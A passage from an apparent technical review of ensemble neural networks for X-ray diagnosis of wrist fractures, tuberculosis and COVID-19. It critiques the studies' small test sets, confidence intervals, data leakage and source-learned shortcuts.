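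The ensemble classified 97.03% of the 978 test images correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 95.71% to 97.96%. The two best single networks each reached 95.71%, so voting cut the errors from 42 to 29. Zhang and colleagues also combined the frontal and side views of each wrist, calling it fractured if either view looked fractured. This raised sensitivity from 95.7% to 98.4% and lowered specificity from 98.4% to 96.7%, a trade-off that many emergency departments would accept.

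Three orthopaedic surgeons averaged 93.7% on the same images and three radiologists 92.5%. The comparison favours the ensemble in two ways. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors did not know the patient's age or how the injury happened, and could not examine the wrist. The networks' thresholds also appear to have been chosen using the test images, an adjustment the doctors did not have. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold where sensitivity plus specificity was highest, and the maximum they quote for each network matches its test results exactly. With almost 1,000 images, choosing thresholds this way probably adds little to the measured accuracy.

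The choice of patients may matter more. Zhang and colleagues excluded old fractures and images in which plaster, jewellery or clothing could affect the reading. They also dropped 16 side views of fractured wrists taken at non-standard angles; the patients may have been in too much pain to position the arm. An emergency department sees all of these patients. All the images came from one hospital, so the narrow interval describes the uncertainty only for similar patients there.

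Kandel and colleagues report much lower scores on bone X-rays. Their best combination for each body part reached a kappa between 0.49 for fingers and 0.70 for elbows. If half the images are abnormal and the ensemble labels half of all images abnormal, accuracy equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so these values correspond to roughly 74% to 85%. The task was harder than finding a distal radius fracture because the label "abnormal" covers more than one kind of problem. Kandel and colleagues also shrank the images to 96 by 96 pixels, while Zhang and colleagues kept the short side at 800. Kandel and colleagues suggest that resolution may explain why their ensemble reached a kappa of 0.51 on the shoulder images, while another ensemble trained on larger versions reached 0.69.

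Their confidence intervals also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because they measure how much the score varied between the ten training runs. A narrow interval of this kind shows that training is stable, but not how much the score would change with other patients.

### Tuberculosis on the same 800 images

Many tuberculosis ensembles use the Shenzhen and Montgomery collections, which together have 800 images. *Ensemble of EfficientNets for the Diagnosis of Tuberculosis* (Oloko-Oba and Viriri, 2021) combines three sizes of EfficientNet, a family of CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. Oloko-Oba and Viriri trained on 75% of each collection and tested on the other 25%. The averaged networks reached 97.44% accuracy on Shenzhen and 95.82% on Montgomery, about three points above the best single network on each.

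The 95.82% accuracy on Montgomery does not fit the description of the test. A quarter of 138 images is 34 or 35, so one error would give 97.1% and two would give 94.1% or 94.3%. The result must therefore involve averaging or additional images that Oloko-Oba and Viriri do not explain. The results for the single networks are stranger. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so it must lie between them, but on Montgomery it is below both for all five networks. The largest, for example, has an accuracy of 92.33%, a sensitivity of 95.41% and a specificity of 93.61%. These numbers cannot all describe the same set of predictions, and they are weak evidence for anything more precise than that the networks did well.

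Other researchers found Montgomery much harder. In *Ensemble deep learning architectures for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis in chest X-rays*, García Seco de Herrera, Yagis and colleagues (2026) applied one method separately to three collections: Shenzhen, Montgomery, and 542 images from Songklanagarind Hospital in Thailand. They used five-fold cross-validation, the same rotation that produces out-of-fold scores for a stacker. It tests on every image once, so the results depend less on one lucky split.

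Their ensemble has two members. One is a multi-scale CNN. The other is an autoencoder, a network that first learns to compress and reconstruct X-rays without labels, and then uses the compressed version for diagnosis. Instead of averaging two scores, García Seco de Herrera and colleagues joined the members' last feature maps and trained a new classifier on the result:

| Collection | Images | AUC, multi-scale CNN alone | AUC, ensemble | Accuracy, ensemble |
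|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 662 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Songklanagarind | 542 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 93% |
| Montgomery | 138 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 77% |

Adding the autoencoder changed the AUC by at most 0.03, while switching image collections changed it by 0.22. García Seco de Herrera and colleagues attribute the low Montgomery result to the small number of images, which is plausible because their networks did not start from ImageNet weights. Qin and colleagues' VGG19, which was pretrained and then trained only on Shenzhen images, reached 82.6% on Montgomery. Training on a larger set of images from another hospital may therefore work better than training on a hundred from the hospital where the network is tested, although the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

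The Thai collection differs from the public ones in that sputum cultures confirmed every tuberculosis case and thoracic radiologists reviewed the networks' mistakes. Most of the single networks' false positives were on images with some other abnormality, such as a prominent heart or a degenerative spine. Most missed cases had faint signs or signs in the upper lungs. The radiologists also noted that the Thai collection contains only active tuberculosis, while the other two include scars from old infections. The definition of "tuberculosis" therefore differs somewhat among the three collections, and a network that learned one definition could lose accuracy on another collection even if it identified every abnormality correctly.

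García Seco de Herrera and colleagues conclude that their ensemble generalizes well across populations, but they did not train a model on one collection and test it on another. Their results show only that the same method can succeed when developers retrain the model at each hospital.

### Pretraining on chest images, and tuning the weights

In *Modality-Specific Deep Learning Model Ensembles Toward Improving TB Detection in Chest Radiographs*, Rajaraman and Antani (2020) tried to make up for the small size of the Shenzhen collection before training on it. According to *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection*, they retrained ImageNet-pretrained CNNs on a large selection of chest X-rays from several institutions, then adapted them to tuberculosis. An ensemble of the best networks reached an accuracy of 94.1% and an AUC of 0.99.

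This is an early version of the idea behind chest foundation models, and it is sensible, but the score alone cannot show that it worked. Oloko-Oba and Viriri's ensemble had no chest pretraining and had a higher reported accuracy on Shenzhen, but it may not have been tested on the same images. A fair comparison would use the same patients to test the same networks with and without the extra pretraining.

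In *Early Tuberculosis Detection via Privacy-Preserving, Adaptive-Weighted Deep Models*, Gasmi, Alanazi and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how CNNs are combined. They used a public compilation of 4,200 chest X-rays, 700 with tuberculosis and 3,500 without. They compared eight CNNs and every pair of them, then used a genetic algorithm to choose how much weight to give each network in the best pair, ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0. Such an algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps the ones that score best, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats.

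Gasmi and colleagues report an accuracy of 98% and conclude that the optimized ensemble significantly outperforms the individual models. Their own results contradict this. The published rates fit a test set of 424 images, 67 of them with tuberculosis, and give these counts:

| Model | Accuracy | Tuberculosis images missed | Healthy images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 alone | 98.58% | 6 of 67 | 0 of 357 |
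| EfficientNetB0 alone | 95.75% | 18 of 67 | 0 of 357 |
| Both, equal weights | 97.64% | 10 of 67 | 0 of 357 |
| Both, weights 0.52 and 0.48 | 98.35% | 7 of 67 | 0 of 357 |
| Both, weights 0.76 and 0.24 | 98.35% | 6 of 67 | 1 of 357 |

The weights chosen by the genetic algorithm recovered most of the accuracy lost by averaging a strong network with a weaker one. The weighted ensemble still classified one fewer image correctly than the strong network alone, but that difference is too small to call the ensemble worse. A developer could have reached about the same accuracy without the second network or the genetic algorithm.

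The 98% accuracy also obscures missed tuberculosis cases, which are the more important error. Calling every test image healthy would already give 84% accuracy, and the best models still missed about one tuberculosis image in eleven. Because ResNet50's AUC was 0.9994, a lower threshold would probably have caught most of those cases while adding a few false alarms, and it would have been a simpler improvement than new weights.

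Gasmi and colleagues present their system as a form of federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without exchanging images. They report no results for individual hospitals and no test on images from outside the compilation. The study therefore cannot show how well the model would perform at a hospital that joins later.

### COVID-19 and the size of the training set

In *The Detection of COVID-19 in Chest X-Rays Using Ensemble CNN Techniques* (2022), Kuzinkovas and Clement set out to test whether small datasets had misled earlier researchers. They trained on COVID-QU-Ex, a public collection with 32,957 usable images divided almost equally among COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They selected 160 informative, non-redundant features per image from each of three CNNs pretrained on ImageNet. They then added 80 measures of image texture and gave all 560 numbers to a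 conventional classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

The best version of the ensemble correctly classified 94.68% of 6,581 test images as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal, compared with 93.37% for the best single CNN. Removing the texture measures lowered the ensemble's accuracy only to 94.67%. When it only had to detect COVID-19, accuracy rose to 98.43% in the results section, or 98.34% in the abstract. This task is easier because most of the ensemble's errors were between other pneumonia and normal lungs, and those no longer count.

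Kuzinkovas and Clement then repeated the work with a smaller public collection of 4,809 images, 790 of them with COVID-19, and tested each trained system on the other collection as well. The figures are for three groups. Those for the other collection are averages over three classifiers, leaving out a fourth that did poorly in both directions:

| Training collection | Best accuracy on its own test images | Average accuracy on the other collection |
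|---|---|---|
| Large (32,957 images) | 94.7% | 96.7% |
| Small (4,809 images) | 98.8% | 70.6% |

The system with the better internal score did far worse on unfamiliar images, so anyone who had seen only the internal results would have chosen the wrong one. Its 70.6% accuracy on the unfamiliar images is less impressive than it sounds, because 52% of them showed other pneumonia, and a program that gave that answer every time would be right 52% of the time.

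The system trained on the large collection kept its accuracy on the small one, where one version reached 98.3%, so high scores do not always fall sharply on other collections. There are two reasons for caution. The small collection seems to be easy, since even single CNNs trained on it scored 97% to 98% on its own test images. The two collections may also share images, because COVID-QU-Ex is itself a compilation of earlier public collections, and Kuzinkovas and Clement do not describe a check for duplicates.

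Kuzinkovas and Clement conclude that the size of the training set directly affects how well a model generalizes. More images very probably help, but the two collections differ in more than size. In the small one, the COVID-19 images came from different sources than the pneumonia and normal images, so a network can learn to recognise the source. To isolate the effect of size, they could have trained a third system on a random few thousand images from the large collection. If it had also fallen to about 70% on unfamiliar images, size would be the likely cause.

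The study's data do not support its claim that the system is more sensitive than a PCR test (97.1% against about 90.7%). The PCR figure is the share of infections the test detects, whereas the system's figure is the share of images already labelled COVID-19 that it classifies the same way. Those labels commonly rest on a PCR test. Infected people whose lungs look normal on an X-ray are also probably underrepresented in such a collection.

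### The studies side by side

| Study | Patients and images | Source | Training / validation / test | Members | Headline result | Confidence interval | Tested on another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardalaç and colleagues, wrist | 275 patients, 542 images | One hospital, Ankara | 434 / 54 / 54 images | Ten detectors, in five ensembles | Average precision 0.864 | None | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, wrist | 3,240 patients, 6,536 images | One hospital, Wuhan | 70 / 15 / 15%, by patient | Three detectors | Accuracy 97.03% | 95.71–97.96% | No |
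| Kandel and colleagues, seven body parts | Patients not given, 40,005 images | MURA, public | 92% training, 8% test | Five CNNs | Kappa 0.49–0.70 | Over ten training runs only | No |
| Oloko-Oba and Viriri, tuberculosis | 138 and 662 images | Montgomery; Shenzhen | 75% training, 25% test, each separately | Three EfficientNets | Accuracy 95.82%; 97.44% | None | No |
| Rajaraman and Antani, tuberculosis | 662 images for the final task | Shenzhen, after pretraining on other chest images | Not in the later reviews | CNNs retrained on chest images | Accuracy 94.1%, AUC 0.99 | Not in the later reviews | Not in the later reviews |
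| Gasmi and colleagues, tuberculosis | Patients not clearly given, 4,200 images | Public compilation | 70 / 10 / 20% stated; results fit 424 test images | ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0 | Accuracy 98% | None | No |
| García Seco de Herrera and colleagues, tuberculosis | 138, 542 and 662 images | Montgomery; Songklanagarind; Shenzhen | Five-fold cross-validation, each separately | Multi-scale CNN and autoencoder | AUC 0.77; 0.97; 0.99 | Variation between folds only | No |
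| Kuzinkovas and Clement, COVID-19 | Patients not given, 32,957 images | COVID-QU-Ex, public | 21,102 / 5,274 / 6,581 images | Three CNNs plus texture measures | Accuracy 98.43% (two groups), 94.68% (three) | None | Yes, one other public collection |

The headline results cannot be ranked against each other because they use four different measures, and even the accuracies come from different diagnostic tasks and mixes of patients. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they suggest that the choice of test images affects results more than combining networks does. Combining networks added 1.3 percentage points in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Kuzinkovas and Clement, and nothing in the study by Gasmi and colleagues. With the same methods, kappa differed by 0.21 between elbows and fingers, and the AUC for tuberculosis differed by 0.22 between the Shenzhen and Montgomery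 datasets.

Only Zhang and colleagues give an interval that reflects the limited number of test images, and only Kuzinkovas and Clement tested on another source. Testing on another source would often have taken little extra work. Oloko-Oba and Viriri and García Seco de Herrera and colleagues already had images from more than one hospital, and only needed to run each finished model on images from the other hospitals.

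### Reviews of the wider literature

These omissions matter more if the studies in the table are typical. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Tuberculosis Detection* (Oloko-Oba and Viriri, 2022) lists 62 studies from a search of four databases for work published between January 2017 and September 2021. Four appear twice, which leaves 58. Of these, 46 used the Shenzhen dataset, the Montgomery dataset or both, and 28, nearly half of the 58, list no images beyond the 800 X-rays in those two datasets.

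Oloko-Oba and Viriri conclude that such systems are promising, and many of the accuracies they collected exceed 90%, with several above 99%. But their tables have no column for whether a study tested on data from a source it had not trained on. The tables also include only the best result when a study reported several, and some rows seem to mix results from different tests. One row lists an accuracy of 98.5% with a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 82%, which no single test could produce. The highest numbers in these tables give an optimistic picture of the field.

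*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts et al., 2021) examined 62 studies of chest X-rays and CT scans from the first months of the pandemic. It concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flaws in the methods, biases in the data, or both. Researchers built those models in a hurry with the few images available in 2020, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to later systems with larger collections, but the developers of later systems still have to show that they avoided the same faults.

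## Errors that come from small test sets and reused data

A published accuracy can mislead even when future patients are just like those in the test set. A small test set may contain unusually easy or unusually hard cases. Developers may also have used the test images to choose between versions of a network, or accidentally included copies of them in the training set. Chance raises a score about as often as it lowers it, but choosing or training on test images nearly always raises it.

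### How far chance can move a score

Kitamura and colleagues' ankle ensemble classified 65 of 80 test cases correctly (81%). Another 80 ankles from the same hospital would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers drew many test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the ensemble's true accuracy.

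The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of cases. It works badly for small tests and for accuracies near 100%. A network that got 40 out of 40 images right would have an interval from 100% to 100%, as if it could never make a mistake. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the formula is erratic in less extreme cases too. With 100 cases, the interval contains the true accuracy 95.2% of the time if that accuracy is 89.4%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 89.3%.

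For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two similar alternatives, one of which is the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For the ankle ensemble, p is 0.8125 and n is 80, which gives

(0.8125 + 0.0240 ± 0.0888) / 1.048 = 0.713 to 0.883

The 81% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from about 71% to 88%. The sensitivity is less certain because it is calculated from only the 40 fractured ankles. The ensemble found 32 of them, or 80%, with an interval of about 65% to 90%. For the network with 40 out of 40, the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%.

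André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared formulas for confidence intervals on samples simulated from the real results of 19 classification models on each of 12 imaging tasks. With only 10 cases, the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. The interval from the usual bootstrap, which redraws cases at random from the test set and recomputes the score each time, contained it 91% of the time. Above 25 cases the difference was negligible, so for most studies the number of cases matters more than the choice of formula. In these simulations, classification typically needed about 250 cases for an interval 10 percentage points wide.

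Turning the textbook formula around gives the number of cases needed for a margin of d on either side:

n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an accuracy near 95% and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02², or about 456 independent cases. Other combinations need the following numbers:

| True accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
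| 90% | 138 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 95% | 73 | 456 | 1,825 |

The same sample sizes apply to sensitivity, but only people with the disease count towards them. If 1% of the people screened have tuberculosis, a programme has to screen about 45,600 people to find 456 cases. Studies can avoid this by selecting diseased and healthy patients separately, as Kitamura and colleagues did. This makes sensitivity and specificity easier to estimate, but the mix of patients no longer resembles a clinic's.

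*Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers on outlining structures in medical images, all from one major conference in 2023. Only one gave confidence intervals, and more than half did not assess variability at all.

### Several images of one patient

All these formulas count independent cases. Two X-rays of the same ankle are not independent, because a fracture that is hard to see in one view is often hard to see in the other. If N images come from patients with m images each, they are worth about

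N / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent images. Here r is the correlation between the network being right on one image and right on another image of the same patient. Kitamura and colleagues' 80 cases supplied 240 single views, on which the ensemble was 76% accurate. If r is 0, the views count as 240 cases and the margin is about 5 points either way. If r is 0.5, they count as 120 and the margin is 8 points. If r is 1, the extra views add nothing, and the margin is 9 points.

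The wrist study by Zhang and colleagues reports an interval for accuracy of 95.71% to 97.96%. This is almost exactly what the Wilson formula gives for 978 independent images, but the images come from about half as many patients. The ensemble missed 4.3% of fractures on single views and 1.6% on both views. If misses on the two views were unrelated, it would have missed only about 0.2% on both. The correlation r between misses on the two views is therefore roughly one third, and an interval for the sensitivity should be about 16% wider than one that treats the images as independent.

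This correction is small but grows with the number of images per patient. With ten images each and the same correlation, the interval should be twice as wide. Dental studies often use a series of X-rays covering the whole mouth, and *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* warns that intervals are too narrow when researchers ignore this clustering.

### What cross-validation can and cannot do

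Cross-validation helps by letting a project with 138 patients test on all of them rather than on about 30, but the sample is still only 138 patients. García Seco de Herrera and colleagues reported 77% accuracy on the Montgomery collection using five-fold cross-validation, and the Wilson interval for 138 cases still runs from about 69% to 83%. Varoquaux's *Cross-validation failure* (2017) gave the same warning about brain imaging, where error bars were about ±10% with 100 people.

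Researchers often compute a confidence interval from the spread of scores across five cross-validation folds. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested this practice on up to 1,850 datasets for each of three learning methods. The datasets were tables of numbers rather than images. Roth set aside half of each dataset and ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half. The nominal 95% interval contained the score on the half set aside only 55% of the time.

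The usual calculation divides the spread of the fold scores by √5, which assumes five independent experiments, but any two of the five training sets share three quarters of their cases. Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier appropriate for five values raised the coverage to 70%. Leaving out the division by √5 raised it to about 87%. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the score on the half set aside is also an estimate. Even so, the intervals that García Seco de Herrera and colleagues could derive from variation between folds would be a poor guide to how the method would perform on new patients.

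### Comparing two networks on the same images

An ensemble paper usually claims that the ensemble is better than its best member. Comparing their separate confidence intervals is a weak way to check this, because both models were scored on the same images. Images that both models get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better, so a paired comparison counts the images that only one model gets right.

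With three views per ankle, Kitamura and colleagues' ensemble classified 65 cases correctly, and its best single model classified 62 correctly. These totals favour the ensemble most strongly if it corrected three of that model's errors and introduced none. Even then, if the two models were equally good, all three cases would favour the same model 25% of the time. The test set is therefore too small to show that the ensemble was better.

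Zhang and colleagues' ensemble made 29 errors on 978 wrist images, and its best member made 42. If the ensemble corrected 13 of those errors and introduced none, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only about once in 4,000 trials. If it corrected all 42 and made 29 new ones, they would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. The actual result is probably closer to the first case, because networks trained on the same images tend to make the same errors. Publishing the number of images that only one of the two models classified correctly would show how likely the difference was to arise by chance.

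Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, estimated how often such claims of superiority may be wrong. They reviewed 126 classification papers from the same 2023 conference. More than 80% put the best result in bold, but only 13% tested whether the difference was statistically significant. The typical lead was one percentage point of accuracy, and the typical test set had 500 images. For 43 papers with enough detail, they calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of these papers.

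The 86% is probably too high for very accurate networks. The papers did not report how many images both methods classified correctly, so Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, a typical value from other imaging tasks. Two networks that are 95% and 94% accurate must both be right on at least 89% of the images, which rules out 67%. In such cases Christodoulou and colleagues used the lowest possible value, which amounts to assuming that the networks never make the same error. Real networks often share errors, which makes small differences between them easier to detect.

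When two networks are tested on the same images, the chance that one's lead is false drops below 5% at about 2.7 × D/d² images, where D is the share of images that exactly one network gets right and d is the difference in accuracy. If D is 15%, a lead of one percentage point requires about 4,000 images, which is in line with Christodoulou and colleagues' estimate of at least eight times the typical 500. If D is 5%, it requires about 1,350. Most small X-ray projects have far fewer than 1,350 images, so they cannot establish a gain of one point.

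### Choosing the best result

Kitamura and colleagues used their 80 held-out cases as a combined "validation-test set". They built all ten possible three-network ensembles from their five networks, plus one ensemble of all five. They compared these 11 ensembles on the 80 cases and reported the best results from the same cases.

The highest-scoring ensemble may just be lucky. Suppose all 11 ensembles have a true accuracy of 80%. On 80 cases, a score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/80), or 4.5 percentage points. If the 11 scores were independent, the highest would on average be 1.59 standard deviations, or about 7 points, too high. But the scores are correlated, because all the ensembles are tested on the same cases and any two of them share at least one network. This multiplies the bias by √(1 − r), where r is now the correlation between the ensembles' scores. The bias is then about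 3 points if r is 0.8 and about 2 if r is 0.9.

In this study, the bias from choosing an ensemble was probably smaller still. With three views, the best ensemble combined all five networks and scored 81%, just ahead of the best three-network ensemble at 80%. Using all five is the natural choice even without seeing any scores. The effect of the training settings, such as the learning rate, is harder to judge. Kitamura and colleagues give ranges for these settings. If they chose the settings by looking at the 80 cases, the 81% is somewhat optimistic, and readers could not tell this from the published comparison.

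The usual remedy is to make design choices on one set of cases and test on another, but splitting the 80 cases into two sets of 40 would have widened the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to 12. Nested cross-validation avoids much of this loss of precision. In each round, the developers make all their choices within the training folds and use the remaining fold only for scoring.

Roth measured the gain from selection on many datasets of different sizes. In one experiment, the program tried several model configurations and kept the one with the best test score. In the other, it changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and kept the best of ten runs. The table shows the average rise in AUC compared with a clean procedure:

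| Cases | Best configuration | Best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.115 | 0.137 |
| 200 | 0.068 | 0.084 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

The last row comes from a smaller group of large datasets. In these, the gain from picking a seed almost disappears, as expected if it came from luck. The gain from picking a configuration remains because some configurations really are better than others, so not all of the 0.115 in the first row is bias. Roth also found that adding similar candidates did little harm. Choosing among 11 algorithms raised the AUC by 0.013, the same as choosing among five. This supports the smaller estimates for the ankle ensembles.

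Selection also happens between studies. Suppose 20 teams each test an equally good network, with a true accuracy of 80%, on 80 different patients. The best of the 20 results will average about 88%, and that result is the most likely to attract attention. With 1,000 patients per team, it would average about 82%. *Systematic Misestimation of Machine Learning Performance in Neuroimaging Studies of Depression* (2019) concludes that many of the most prominent results in its field may be strongly overestimated for this reason. It recommends that researchers keep a promising model trained on few people and test it on many, which is encouraging for small projects. The best published score on the 800 public images used in tuberculosis research deserves similar caution, because so many teams use them.

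### When test images reach the training set

Data leakage occurs when information from the test images reaches the model or influences the choices made in building it. The largest effects come from splitting images into training and test sets without keeping each patient's images together. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment by Yagis and colleagues in which only the split changed. Accuracy was 94% when slices of the same person's brain scan could be in both sets, and 66% when each person's slices were kept in one set.

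Other types of scan show a similar pattern. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* examined OCT, which images the layers of the retina in cross-section. In one version of a popular public collection, the training and test sets had a 92% overlap, and networks scored markedly lower on a later version with no overlap. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart MRI, also reports that published papers on medical image classification usually exceed 95% accuracy when they divide images randomly, but get 60% to 90% when they test on separate patients. This comparison is weaker evidence because the papers also differ in other ways.

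None of these experiments used X-rays, and the drop would probably be smaller than 28 points in an X-ray project, because neighbouring slices of a scan are nearly identical, whereas frontal and side views of a wrist look quite different. Repeated chest X-rays of the same patient are more worrying because a network can identify people from them.

Another risk is that merged public collections can contain the same image twice. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, looked for duplicates in three public collections of brain MRI scans. They shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, adjusted for brightness and contrast, and treated two images as duplicates if their pixel values correlated at 0.98 or higher. In the most widely used collection, 460 of 1,600 test images had a near-copy in the training set. That collection also contained 83% of the images in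 another, so researchers who trained on the first and tested on the second were mostly testing on training images.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine types of network and found that scores did not fall when they removed the 460 duplicates from the test set. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares correct in each class, rose by 0.9 points on average, and the best network scored 95.0% both with and without the duplicates. This result is evidence that leakage does not always explain a high score. The researchers suggest that 12 rounds of training with strong augmentation may not have been enough for the networks to memorise individual images, or that the duplicates were no easier than the rest.

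But removing duplicates does not remove other images of the same patients. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 of the test images to a patient, and 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Their comparison shows that exact copies added little beyond the remaining leaks. It does not contradict the Alzheimer's experiment, in which no patient had images in both the training and test sets.

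In a public collection of children's chest X-rays, a common fingerprinting method for finding duplicates flagged 93% of the test images because all chest X-rays look alike. A stricter correlation test found no duplicates among the 624 test images. So not all public X-ray collections are contaminated, and a developer who relies on fingerprinting could discard a good test set.

Augmentation can also create duplicates. If a developer rotates and flips the images before splitting them into training and test sets, altered copies of training images end up in the test set. Roth tested a similar error in tabular data by copying cases of the rarer class before the split to balance the classes. This raised the AUC by 0.247 with 50 cases and by 0.069 with 2,000. Developers can avoid the problem by splitting the patients first and augmenting only the training images.

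Stopping training when the test score is highest is a subtler leak. Roth found that it raised AUC by 0.008 on average and inflated it in 76% of the datasets. Rescaling with an average calculated from all the data, a textbook example of leakage, changed AUC by less than 0.001 on average. These effects may differ in size for CNNs, which have more capacity to memorise individual cases than most of the methods Roth tested, but their ranking is a sensible guide to what to check first.

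### Thirteen models on the Montgomery images

Unlike most of the ensemble studies above, Qin and colleagues' tuberculosis study, published in August 2026, tested its models on images from another country and reported how far the scores fell. They trained nine networks and four ensembles on the Shenzhen images and tested all 13 on the Montgomery images. The single networks' AUCs fell from almost 1 on the training images to between 0.704 and 0.856 on the Montgomery images. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation at a single centre significantly overestimates how well such models perform.

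The best ensemble, a weighted average of the nine networks, had an AUC of 0.880 on Montgomery (95% interval 0.812 to 0.935). VGG19, chosen as the best single network for its F1, had an AUC of 0.853 (0.786 to 0.917), and EfficientNetV2S had a slightly higher 0.856. The ensemble's lead over these two networks is 0.024 to 0.027, much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these AUCs.

The gain could be real even though the intervals overlap, because the models were tested on the same 138 people. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the lead over VGG19 would be statistically clear only if the two AUCs had a correlation above about 0.9 across repeated samples of patients. That is possible, since VGG19 is part of the ensemble, but Qin and colleagues report no paired comparison. Their P values, all below 0.001 for the single networks, test only whether a network gives higher scores to people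 with tuberculosis than to people without it, which is much easier to show.

Qin and colleagues also chose the weighted average as the best model by comparing F1 scores on the Montgomery images, so these images served partly as a validation set. If the four ensembles were equally good and their AUCs had a correlation of 0.9, picking the highest would raise the reported AUC by about 0.01. VGG19's score has a similar bias, since it was the best of nine. Selection therefore inflates both scores a little, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the difference between them.

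Qin and colleagues describe the ensemble's weights in two conflicting ways. In one passage, they give each network a weight based on its AUC on the "independent validation dataset", their phrase elsewhere for Montgomery. In another, they base the weights on the internal test images from Shenzhen. The first method would be leakage, because it would use the test patients' labels to build the model.

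Weighting the nine networks by AUC makes the winning ensemble almost a plain average. Their AUCs range from 0.704 to 0.856, so dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.10 to 0.12, and equal weights would be 0.11. Qin and colleagues credit the ensemble's success to giving the better networks more influence, but with weights this similar, they have only slightly more. The ensemble more likely succeeded because averaging nine networks reduced the random part of their errors.

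Qin and colleagues put the other three ensembles at a disadvantage by fitting them on the networks' near-perfect scores for the training images. They attribute the weaker results of two of these ensembles to overfitting on small validation datasets, but the fitting method is a simpler explanation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well stacking would perform with out-of-fold scores, which come from networks that were not trained on the images being scored. In Roth's experiments, stacking with out-of-fold scores did not inflate the results.

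The most serious problem is that the weighted average's published results contradict each other. Its accuracy on Montgomery is given as 0.783, which means 108 correct answers and 30 errors among the 138 people. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). With 30 errors, it is highest if the ensemble finds all 58 people with tuberculosis and all 30 errors are false positives:

2 × 58 / (2 × 58 + 30) = 116 / 146 = 0.79

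The published F1 is 0.861, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The F1 does not match the published precision of 0.898 and recall of 0.897 either, because their harmonic mean is also about 0.90.

The mistake affects the main conclusion. If the accuracy is right, the ensemble made six more errors than VGG19, which had an accuracy of 82.6%. This would contradict Qin and colleagues' claim that the ensemble was better on every measure. If the F1 is right, the ensemble made about 14 to 19 errors and had an accuracy of 86% to 90%, clearly higher than VGG19's. The AUC of 0.880 does not depend on the threshold and may be correct in either case. One line in the paper giving the numbers of true and false positives and negatives would show which figure is wrong.

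## How networks learn features of the data source instead of the disease

If the diseased and healthy images come from different sources, a network can learn to recognize the source instead of the disease. Keeping each patient's images together and removing duplicates does not prevent this. If every COVID-19 image comes from one collection and every healthy image from another, anything that distinguishes the collections predicts the label, even the style of the letter "R" that marks the patient's right side. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not a sign of the disease. Using a shortcut lowers the training loss and, because the internal test images come from the same two collections, also raises the test score. At a hospital that puts the same "R" on every X-ray, a network that relied only on the letter would do no better than guessing.

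Networks can easily identify the source of an X-ray. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a CNN to recognise which of three US hospital systems had taken a chest X-ray. It was right for 99.95% of images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 99.98% from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 95.6% from a network in Indiana. Side markers were especially informative, but erasing them would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the CNN could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average. Rafferty and Rajan also got near-perfect results when they trained a network to tell four large public collections apart.

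### COVID-19 from one collection, healthy lungs from another

Many COVID-19 detectors from 2020 were trained on positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, with positive images from the GitHub collection and negative images from ChestX-ray14. They also built a second dataset that they expected to be fairer, because all its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 1,596 positive images from BIMCV-COVID-19+ and 96,270 negative images from PadChest. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 on one dataset and tested it on new patients from both.

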